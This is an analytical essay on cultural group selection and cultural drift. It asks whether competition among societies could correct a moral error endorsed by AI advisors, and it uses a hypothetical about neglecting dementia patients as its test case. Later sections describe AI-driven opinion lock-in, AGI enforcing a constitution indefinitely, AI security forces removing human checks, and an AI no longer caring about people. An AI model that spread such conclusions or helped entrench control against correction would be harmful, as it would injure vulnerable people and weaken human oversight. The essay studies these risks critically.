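Whether groups copy each other depends above all on whether they can see what works. In Maine, lobster fishers belong to local groups, called harbour gangs, that compete for fishing territory. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radios with good bookkeeping, either of which might help a gang. Rivals can see the antenna on a boat, work out that its owner has a radio, and buy one themselves. Because they cannot see a good bookkeeping system, it might spread only as gangs that never develop one tend to fail and gangs that have one expand, which is as slow as clans dying out.

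Many of the norms that matter most to morality resemble the bookkeeping. The Japanese travellers could watch Prussian troops drill, and everyone knew that Prussia had won in 1871. It would have been much harder for them to see what a country gains when its police do not beat confessions out of prisoners, because the benefit, if there is one, is largely that wrongful convictions and grudges are avoided.

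Even a visible norm spreads slowly if its benefits go to people who have no say in adopting it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Swiss men could see women voting in Germany and Austria from 1919, but they rejected the same reform in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. The reform was easy to copy, but Switzerland was rich and safe without it, so the men who had to approve it could not see that they were losing anything.

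Delay hides benefits too, since a new way of raising children may take thirty years to show results. People also sometimes decline a more productive way of life that they can see. Zhang and Mace describe hunter-gatherers in Scandinavia who lived in the same region as farmers for up to 40 generations, or about a thousand years, with little or no intermarriage. Elsewhere around the Baltic, foragers gradually took up farming without many farmers moving in.

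Some kinds of norm may change slowly wherever they occur. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* (Currie and Mace, 2014) reconstructs how features of social organisation changed among the peoples of sub-Saharan Africa, and among those of island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The features that changed relatively fast in one region tended to do so in the other. If this holds more widely, a bad norm of a slow-changing kind could persist almost everywhere, and its persistence would not be a sign that it was useful.

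### Hanson's argument that selection has weakened

All these estimates come from a world of many separate societies that often failed. The economist Robin Hanson argues that this world has largely disappeared. In his view, cultural evolution keeps a society's shared norms healthy only when cultures vary widely, selection is strong enough that cultures with worse norms often lose, norms drift slowly within each culture, and the environment changes slowly enough for selection to keep up.

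Hanson says the world met these conditions fairly well three hundred years ago. Most people lived in poor farming communities that differed considerably, distrusted novelty, and often suffered famine, disease and war. Since then, trade, schooling and mass media have merged many of those communities into a few large cultures, whose elites increasingly share one outlook. Wealth and peace let societies survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Moral campaigners change norms quickly and are admired for it, while technology changes the conditions the norms have to suit. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms that selection does not guide.

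He thinks cultural evolution still works for technology and business methods, which keep improving because thousands of companies compete and many go bankrupt every year. He thinks it fails for norms that everybody shares, such as how many years young people should spend in education, because no company can easily escape them. A society could therefore grow richer for a long time while its basic norms became less able to sustain it.

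A result that geneticists use for harmful mutations shows why drift matters so much. Suppose that in every generation a share u of the societies that have a useful norm lose it through drift. Suppose also that societies without the norm fail more often, by a share s, and that copies of the surviving societies replace them. The proportion of societies without the norm then settles at

u / s.

If the rate of drift, u, is 1 per cent and the strength of selection, s, is 10 per cent, a tenth of societies lack the norm at any time. If u rises to 5 per cent, half do. Once u equals s, every society eventually loses the norm. On Hanson's account, u has risen while s has fallen, so drift may have caught up with selection for many norms without anyone noticing.

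The formula leaves out people who deliberately restore a norm or improve on it. Suppose there is no selection, 1 per cent of the societies with the norm lose it in each generation, and reformers bring it back in 3 per cent of the societies without it. In the long run, a quarter of societies lack the norm, whereas all of them would without the reformers. So a norm need not decline when selection is weak, and the result depends on why people change their norms and whether their reasons are good.

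### Fewer cultures

Cultures are hard to count, so researchers often count languages instead. Zhang and Mace report that people speak about 6,000 languages today, compared with an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 before farming spread. At least 3,000 of today's languages are endangered. Linguists writing between 1992 and 2000 predicted that 90 per cent would be extinct or no longer learned by children by the end of this century. More recent forecasts are lower. In 2022 Lindell Bromham and colleagues estimated that about 1,500 languages, roughly a fifth of the total, could disappear by 2100.

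Even in New Guinea, nearly a quarter of the languages are now threatened, mainly because of recent pressures from outside the groups that speak them.

Whole peoples have also disappeared. Wilczynski (2025) counted more than 100 that became extinct in 100 years, through causes that included assimilation and genocide. Most of these losses took place in democracies with a reputation for protecting minorities, such as the United States, Australia and Canada. Hardly anyone would say that these extinctions weeded out moral error. A small people could disappear because its neighbours were numerous and well armed, whether its own norms were good or bad.

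Languages are an imperfect measure of variety in norms. Most Irish people stopped speaking Irish during the nineteenth century, but they did not adopt England's religion, and they became more opposed to English rule. Norms can also converge while languages survive, as when parents in Seoul and Madrid come to agree that a child should go to university. The loss of languages therefore broadly supports Hanson's claim about variety, but it doesn't show how many norms have disappeared.

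### States that do not die

The evidence that selection among states has weakened is stronger. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed at some time since 1816. By 2000, 66 of them had died, 50 through violence. Almost all the violent deaths happened before the Second World War ended. The main exception is South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition drove it out within seven months.

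States still disappear by agreement or by breaking up, as East Germany, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia did between 1990 and 1993. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that governments still try to conquer their neighbours. But a badly run state now has a good chance of surviving simply because others recognise its borders. Somalia went without an effective national government for about two decades after 1991, and no neighbour annexed it.

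Selection through the death of states has, for practical purposes, stopped. If the yearly risks in the earlier example fell by a factor of ten, to 0.05 and 0.04 per cent, the better norm would take about 44,000 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of states.

The decline of conquest is mostly good news. Conquest killed enormous numbers of people, and nobody should want it back for the sake of better norms. But its decline may also have removed one way of breaking up entrenched interest groups. *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (Richerson and Boyd, 1997) cites the economist Mancur Olson's theory about why West Germany and Japan grew so quickly after 1945. Olson thought that small organised groups, such as cartels, gradually learn to exploit a stable society's institutions for their own benefit, and that defeat had temporarily cleared those groups away. A country that never loses a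 war has to dismantle them on purpose, against the opposition of everyone who profits from them.

### Does selection continue by other routes?

Hanson's critics can accept much of this and still deny that the world has become one culture. Norms still differ enormously. Nearly 40 countries allow same-sex couples to marry, while more than 60 treat sex between men as a crime. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev studied surveys taken in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged overall. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest. But neighbouring countries became more alike, so the world seems to be forming several large cultural blocs.

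That leaves variation for selection to act on, though a few blocs provide far fewer independent trials than thousands of villages did.

People can still compare societies and move between them. About 304 million people lived outside their country of birth in 2024, roughly twice as many as in 1990. But *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes that migration can reduce variety if newcomers do not take up the local culture.

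Imitation also continues, and news of another country's success travels faster than ever. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before China began to open its economy, and was impressed by what he saw. Market reforms spread through most of the communist world over the next fifteen years. China's leaders copied the factories and foreign investment but not Japan's elections.

Richerson and colleagues write that for most of history institutions changed too slowly for individuals to notice, but that people today can see them changing. Hanson and his critics agree on this but disagree about whether people are now copying what works or only following one another.

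### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main evidence that norms have drifted in a harmful direction is falling fertility. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. In most rich countries the figure is well below 2.1, the level that keeps a population steady without immigration. In South Korea it was 0.75 in 2024, and at that rate each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

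Hanson blames low fertility on norms that rich societies share, including long education, late marriage, demanding standards of parenting and declining religion. He considers low fertility an unusually clear sign of failure because a culture whose members do not replace themselves will shrink, whatever its other merits, unless it keeps recruiting outsiders. He also expects a smaller population to produce fewer inventions.

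Births can fall without norms drifting blindly. Contraception has become cheap and reliable. Most children now survive, whereas around 1800 more than two in five died before the age of five, so parents no longer need six births to be confident of raising two or three adults. Many people may be having the families they want, which would be a sensible response to new conditions, although the population could still shrink.

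In one respect, falling birth rates make selection stronger. When most people have one or two children, a minority that has six grows very quickly relative to the rest. The Amish, a Protestant group in North America that rejects much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. If that growth continued and the rest of the US population stayed the same size, they would be half the country in about two centuries. Hanson expects small, closed and very fertile groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews to gradually replace today's dominant culture.

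Two centuries is fast compared with the death of clans or states. But a group can shrink through departures as well as deaths. If each couple raises six children, the group stops growing once two thirds of them leave. Only a small minority of Amish children leave now. Larger groups have changed much more. In Quebec, where Catholic families were once famous for their size, births fell below the replacement level within about a decade in the 1960s. A culture with few children can also last a long time by winning converts. In eighteenth-century London, deaths outnumbered births for decades, yet the city grew because people kept moving in from the countryside, and its fashions and opinions spread back to the villages they had left.

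### Could maladaptive norms be morally better?

Hanson calls a norm "maladaptive" if it reduces a culture's ability to survive and spread. Such a norm may still be morally right. Births fell partly because girls stayed at school and women became freer to choose whether and when to marry. If those changes are moral improvements, selection for high fertility works against moral progress wherever it favors groups that reverse them.

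Romania shows how badly a policy that raises births can treat people. In 1966 its communist government banned most abortions, when contraceptives were already hard to get. The average number of children per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 in a year. The rate then fell as women turned to illegal abortions, which killed roughly 10,000 women before the regime ended in 1989. The ban would have been just as cruel if it had raised the birth rate permanently and Romania had outgrown its neighbours.

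Hanson replies that someone who believes equality between men and women is right presumably wants it to last. If the societies that practise it shrink while more fertile, less equal ones grow, hardly anyone may enjoy it in a few centuries. People who care about a norm therefore have a reason to ask whether it can survive competition, even if survival has nothing to do with what makes it right.

The risk that a valuable norm such as equality might someday disappear is a good reason to look for ways to make it easier to sustain, for example by making it easier for women to combine children with a career. Abandoning equality because of that risk makes little sense, since a government that did so would cause the loss immediately.

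## Could selection correct a moral error that AI systems endorse?

An AI-endorsed conclusion is a moral or philosophical claim that people accept mainly because AI systems recommend it. Suppose the systems most countries rely on start advising that people with advanced dementia, who can no longer make plans, have no moral claim on anyone except to be free of pain. The systems give careful arguments that are hard to rebut. Hospitals, insurers and courts already consult them on difficult cases, and within ten years almost all of these institutions have adopted the conclusion. Care homes keep such patients sedated, stop arranging visits, and no longer treat their infections.

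Almost everyone today would call this wrong, so it can serve as a test case. The most dangerous errors that AI systems endorse would probably be ones nobody yet recognises, but selection would have to remove them in the same way. Some societies would have to reject the conclusion, and the societies that accepted it would have to become weaker or less attractive as a result. Those societies would then have to change their minds or lose out while change was still possible.

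### Too few dissenters

Let p be the share of societies that hold a norm, and let s be the yearly disadvantage of holding it. When s is small, the share changes each year by about

−s × p × (1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when societies are evenly divided and falls to zero as they come to agree, because selection can act only on differences between societies. The table assumes 200 countries and a 5 per cent disadvantage, in line with the yearly chance of copying in the earlier example.

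| Share holding the norm | Countries that reject it | p(1 − p) | Countries that drop it per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 2 | about 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 99 per cent of countries hold the norm, about one country drops it every ten years. The share would take some 92 years to fall to a half, then another 44 to fall to a tenth. In practice, either of the two dissenting countries might adopt the majority view first, and selection would stop if both did.

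A few companies already advise a very large number of people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures show how quickly moral opinion could converge, but not that it is converging, because many people use both and most of what they ask has nothing to do with morality. If the courts and hospitals of 200 countries consulted the same three systems, their judgements would be closer to three independent judgements than to 200.

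Slavery also once had near-unanimous acceptance, and it ended largely because people inside slaveholding societies turned against it. People could also abandon the dementia conclusion if dissent kept arising, so it matters whether those who rely on AI advice would still come to doubt it.

### How a shared mistake can sustain itself

AI systems learn what people believe from what people write and how they rate the systems' answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could become a feedback loop. A system repeats people's beliefs, and they take its answers as independent support for those beliefs. The next version then learns from people who have become more confident, so everyone counts the same evidence many times.

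In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving honest but imprecise evidence and also hears the AI's opinion, which draws on everybody's beliefs. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group settles on a false answer if

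(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise finds the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25 and they get it right. With weights of 0.2, it is 4 and they get it wrong, even though good evidence never stops arriving. Their shared confidence grows so fast that new evidence hardly affects it.

The threshold looks very easy to cross with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The people in the model also never realise that the AI learned its opinion from them, and anyone who did would discount it. Outside the model, people and AI systems can check facts for themselves. Such checks are a weaker safeguard for moral questions, since a nurse who doubts whether a patient's life still matters cannot settle the question by measurement.

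The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,000 users over roughly a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users, all six measures suggested less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and cannot yet say why the drops occurred.

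They also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. Opinions on all four topics ended up near one extreme. Since the simulated people had nobody else to consult and no new facts to consider, the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

### An error that costs its holders little

Societies that accepted the dementia conclusion might gain from it. The World Health Organization estimates that dementia cost the world about $1.3 trillion in 2019, roughly 1.5 per cent of global output. About half of that was unpaid care by relatives, who could otherwise have been earning. A country that neglected these patients would have slightly more to spend on everything else.

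The conclusion would also lead some people to protest, stop trusting doctors or move abroad, because patients have children who love them and most people know that they may develop dementia themselves. This example is more hopeful than many others, because people who accept a similar conclusion about foreigners or farm animals have no reason to fear that it will one day apply to them.

Even if the conclusion did weaken a society, the benefits of AI could easily hide the harm. Suppose that using AI throughout its institutions makes a country 20 per cent richer, and that the mistaken conclusion makes it 1 per cent poorer. The country is still almost 19 per cent richer than one without AI. Its neighbours have good reason to copy it, and the conclusion spreads with the technology, much as cruel norms once spread with horses and steel. A country that used AI but rejected its advice on dementia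 would do better still, but somebody there would have to separate the good advice from the bad, and the error survives because people can't tell which is which.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that AI weakens the link between a harmful culture and the failure of the society that holds it. A society whose norms left people sick, unwilling to work or too few to defend themselves could not last long, but such a society can last much longer if machines do most of the work and the fighting.

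AI could also weaken the unrest that has often forced rulers to change course. Governments have always needed willing soldiers and police to suppress protests. In Brazil, army officers asked not to be sent to hunt runaway slaves, and slavery ended soon afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI security forces would remove this restraint. The relatives of dementia patients could still vote where elections are free, so the danger is greatest where refusal and revolt are the only checks.

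### When assistants hold people to old values

A personal AI assistant could slow moral change even if it had no moral outlook of its own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with an assistant that learns its user's values from past behaviour and acts on them. As conditions change, values that once served people well begin to serve them badly. People experiment a little, move towards the values of those around them and learn from experience, while their assistants pull them back towards their earlier values.

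Without the experimenting and the neighbours, the model has two equations. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would suit current conditions best:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly the person learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person's values end up behind by a distance of

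(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

In the standard settings, w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1. People then lag by 40 steps' worth of change, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. If α rises to 0.5, they lag by 120 steps' worth.

After a sudden change in conditions, recovery was especially slow when the assistant had a strong influence (α above 0.25) and updated slowly (λ below 0.1). People in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, and theirs did, so they kept using it throughout. In the basic model, this is a long delay rather than the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe, because their proof of stability implies that people eventually catch up if conditions stop changing. In an extension of the model, people also learn about the world through the assistant, and the delay grows without limit as the share of their experience that comes through it approaches 100 per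 cent.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's influence weakens whenever its user's values fit conditions badly and returns once they fit again. In their simulation, this let people adjust, but an assistant that kept its old picture of the user began to pull the user back toward their old values as soon as its influence returned. The assistant therefore also had to update that picture faster during the change.

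To work this way, a real assistant would need some sign that its user's values were failing, such as repeated disappointment. A hospital manager who accepted the dementia conclusion would see no such sign, because the harm would fall on the patients. The model also assumes that the right direction of change is whatever suits current conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions might favour something terrible, such as weaker protection of human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values would then do some good. One that remembered how its user had felt about an ailing mother in 2026 might even slow the spread of the dementia conclusion.

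Another extension, closer to the worked case, adds a constant pull towards the values that developers give their systems. In one example, two communities never meet, their conditions favour opposite values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values lie at 0. With the standard settings and a developer's pull of 0.1, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the distance between them and removes three quarters of the variance that selection could have used. Because the pull is constant, the lost variance does not return over time.

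### Would better advice survive competition?

Some AI systems might refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and people might prefer those that do refuse. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how such a system could make people behave better for a while but leave fewer cooperative people in the long run.

In their example, two strangers can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people always cheat when they can. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation for its own sake, and cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to. Nobody can tell the two types apart, so when fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone cheats and gets 1.

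Each person now chooses an AI agent to act for them, and the other party can see which kind it is. Moral AI can only cooperate, while unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI can safely cooperate with a moral AI. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, then 70 per cent of those choose moral AI, and conditional cooperators' average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.3. Selfish people get more, about 2.1, because they can cheat every moral AI they meet.

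Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline to one person in six, and by then nobody finds moral AI worth using. Without moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40 per cent, because both types would have kept receiving a payoff of 1.

A right to refuse can prevent this. If people can decline to deal with anyone who uses unconstrained AI, selfish people may adopt moral AI too, to avoid being left out, and both types then do equally well. In other possible outcomes, selfish people keep their advantage.

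The model covers selection among people, but selection among societies could work in the opposite direction. The average payoff in the example is about 1.8 instead of 1 while moral AI is in use, so a society that used it would outperform one that did not, at least until its conditional cooperators dwindled. As with the villages and their canal, the result would depend on how much societies differed.

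Hospitals could face a similar problem. A hospital that ignored the dementia conclusion would have to pay for more care, so its competitors could undercut it. It would do better if enough families refused to use hospitals that acted on that conclusion.

### Before the damage shows

If the dementia conclusion gradually made people distrust doctors and dread old age, thirty years might pass before it clearly weakened a country. By then the conclusion could be very hard to remove.

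Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a government could use AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to keep a set of rules in force indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it authority over the machines that do the work of police and soldiers, and store copies of it in several places. If the system later seemed to drift, an original copy could check it. But if the original contained the dementia conclusion, each check would restore that error if the system had moved away from it.

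AI could also remove other sources of change. Moral views have often changed because older people died and younger people thought differently, but people who can design their successors, whether AI systems or children, may choose ones who agree with them. A world government would have no rivals, and even with many governments, conquest would stop changing norms if defence became much easier than attack.

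Forethought adds that lock-in doesn't require permanent control at the outset. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

All this is speculative. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a goal and be sure it keeps it, and many rulers have tried and failed to make their laws permanent. But rules would not need to be anywhere near permanent to stop selection from correcting an error. In the 99 per cent example, countries need about 92 years of steady copying to bring the error down to a half, and rules that resisted revision for one lifetime would last for most of that time.

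### Why the error might not last

AI companies give their systems different rules. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic set some limits that users cannot change, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control. Governments may also insist on systems that reflect local values. If one widely used system rejected the dementia conclusion, countries that relied on it might too, and selection would then have differences between countries to act on.

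Rival systems may be less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same text and increasingly from one another's output. Tomašev and colleagues modelled two people who never meet but whose assistants learn from each other. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they came to resemble each other more than they resembled their users. Even when companies disagree about what a system should refuse to do, their systems can also agree about who counts morally.

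One large advantage of relying on a few AI systems is that it might allow the quickest correction of moral errors. A developer that discovered a mistake in its system's moral advice could change that advice for hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas British campaigners took nearly fifty years to get from their first national committee against the slave trade to the emancipation act. The developer's correction would depend on somebody at the company recognising the mistake, and would not require any society to fail.

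AI could also make selection much faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural evolution, and it could reveal benefits that outsiders now struggle to see. For example, it could compare the records of thousands of care homes and find that where staff talk to patients, the patients are calmer and their families happier. If better information raised the yearly chance of copying from 5 to 50 per cent, the share of countries holding the error would fall from 99 per cent to half in about nine years instead of 92.

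The gain from faster copying depends on what the AI compares. If it compares only costs and survival among patients who can still make plans, the error will spread faster. Norms could also change quickly without improving, which is the danger Hanson sees in cultural drift.

A more optimistic argument is that any successful society will arrive at much the same basic morality. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) applies this argument to AI as well as people. A group with no rule against killing its own members is likely to die out, so any intelligent social beings that need to cooperate will probably adopt one. This gives some reason to expect societies to reject AI advice that would make cooperation impossible.

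Selection does much less for people whose cooperation nobody needs, such as patients with advanced dementia. Sekatskaya raises a similar worry about humanity as a whole, that an AI able to rewrite itself might see no reason to keep caring about people once it no longer needed them.

### Keeping differences on purpose

One way to preserve variation is to stagger adoption, so that some hospitals or districts start following AI advice several years after others. Doctors test new treatments in a similar way. Comparing early and late districts could reveal harm before the whole country followed the advice. Districts are better suited to this than countries, because a late district still has the protection of the national army and funding from national taxes, while a country that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the pressure to adopt AI is likely to be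 strong.

If AI advice on diagnosis and treatment would save 200 people a year in a district, delaying it there for five years would mean 1,000 avoidable deaths. Far fewer people would die if every district could use AI for diagnosis at once and only its advice on whose interests count were introduced in stages. The two are not always easy to separate, since a recommendation to withhold antibiotics from a dementia patient may look like an ordinary medical judgement.

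Someone also has to decide what to measure. Survival rates and spending might look fine in the early districts. To notice the harm, researchers would have to record how long patients spent sedated or alone, and they would do so only if they already thought it might matter.

Communities that opted out of advanced AI altogether would preserve more of the variation in moral norms. The Amish show that a group can refuse much of modern technology and still grow, but they live in a rich country that defends them and buys what they produce. Opting out might mean worse medicine and lower incomes, and children born into such a community would live with these disadvantages without having chosen them. A policy that protected every unusual community would also protect some with terrible norms. At a minimum, members would need a real chance to leave, and children would need an education that made leaving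 possible.

Selection would need more than a handful of such communities to work at a reasonable speed. If 10 per cent of societies opt out, p(1 − p) is 0.09, about nine times its value when 1 per cent do. Isolation is also a problem. In another extension of Tomašev and colleagues' model, people who ignore anyone with very different values can form lasting clusters, which preserves variety but stops the clusters from learning from one another.

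Developers could instead build variety into AI itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest constitutions with different principles for different contexts, so that communities could keep their own values without giving up the technology. Users would lose much less this way than by opting out, but the developer would still decide which questions have more than one acceptable answer, and might treat the dementia conclusion as settled in every version. Separate developers with different training data and different ethics advisers would be a better safeguard, but they would have to pay for much of the same work twice.

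If a community survives only because others protect or subsidise it, it will not outcompete anyone, so selection will not spread its norms. The community could still help people who had begun to doubt the AI's advice. For example, they could visit one of its care homes, where the staff still talked to their patients, and see what their own country had given up.
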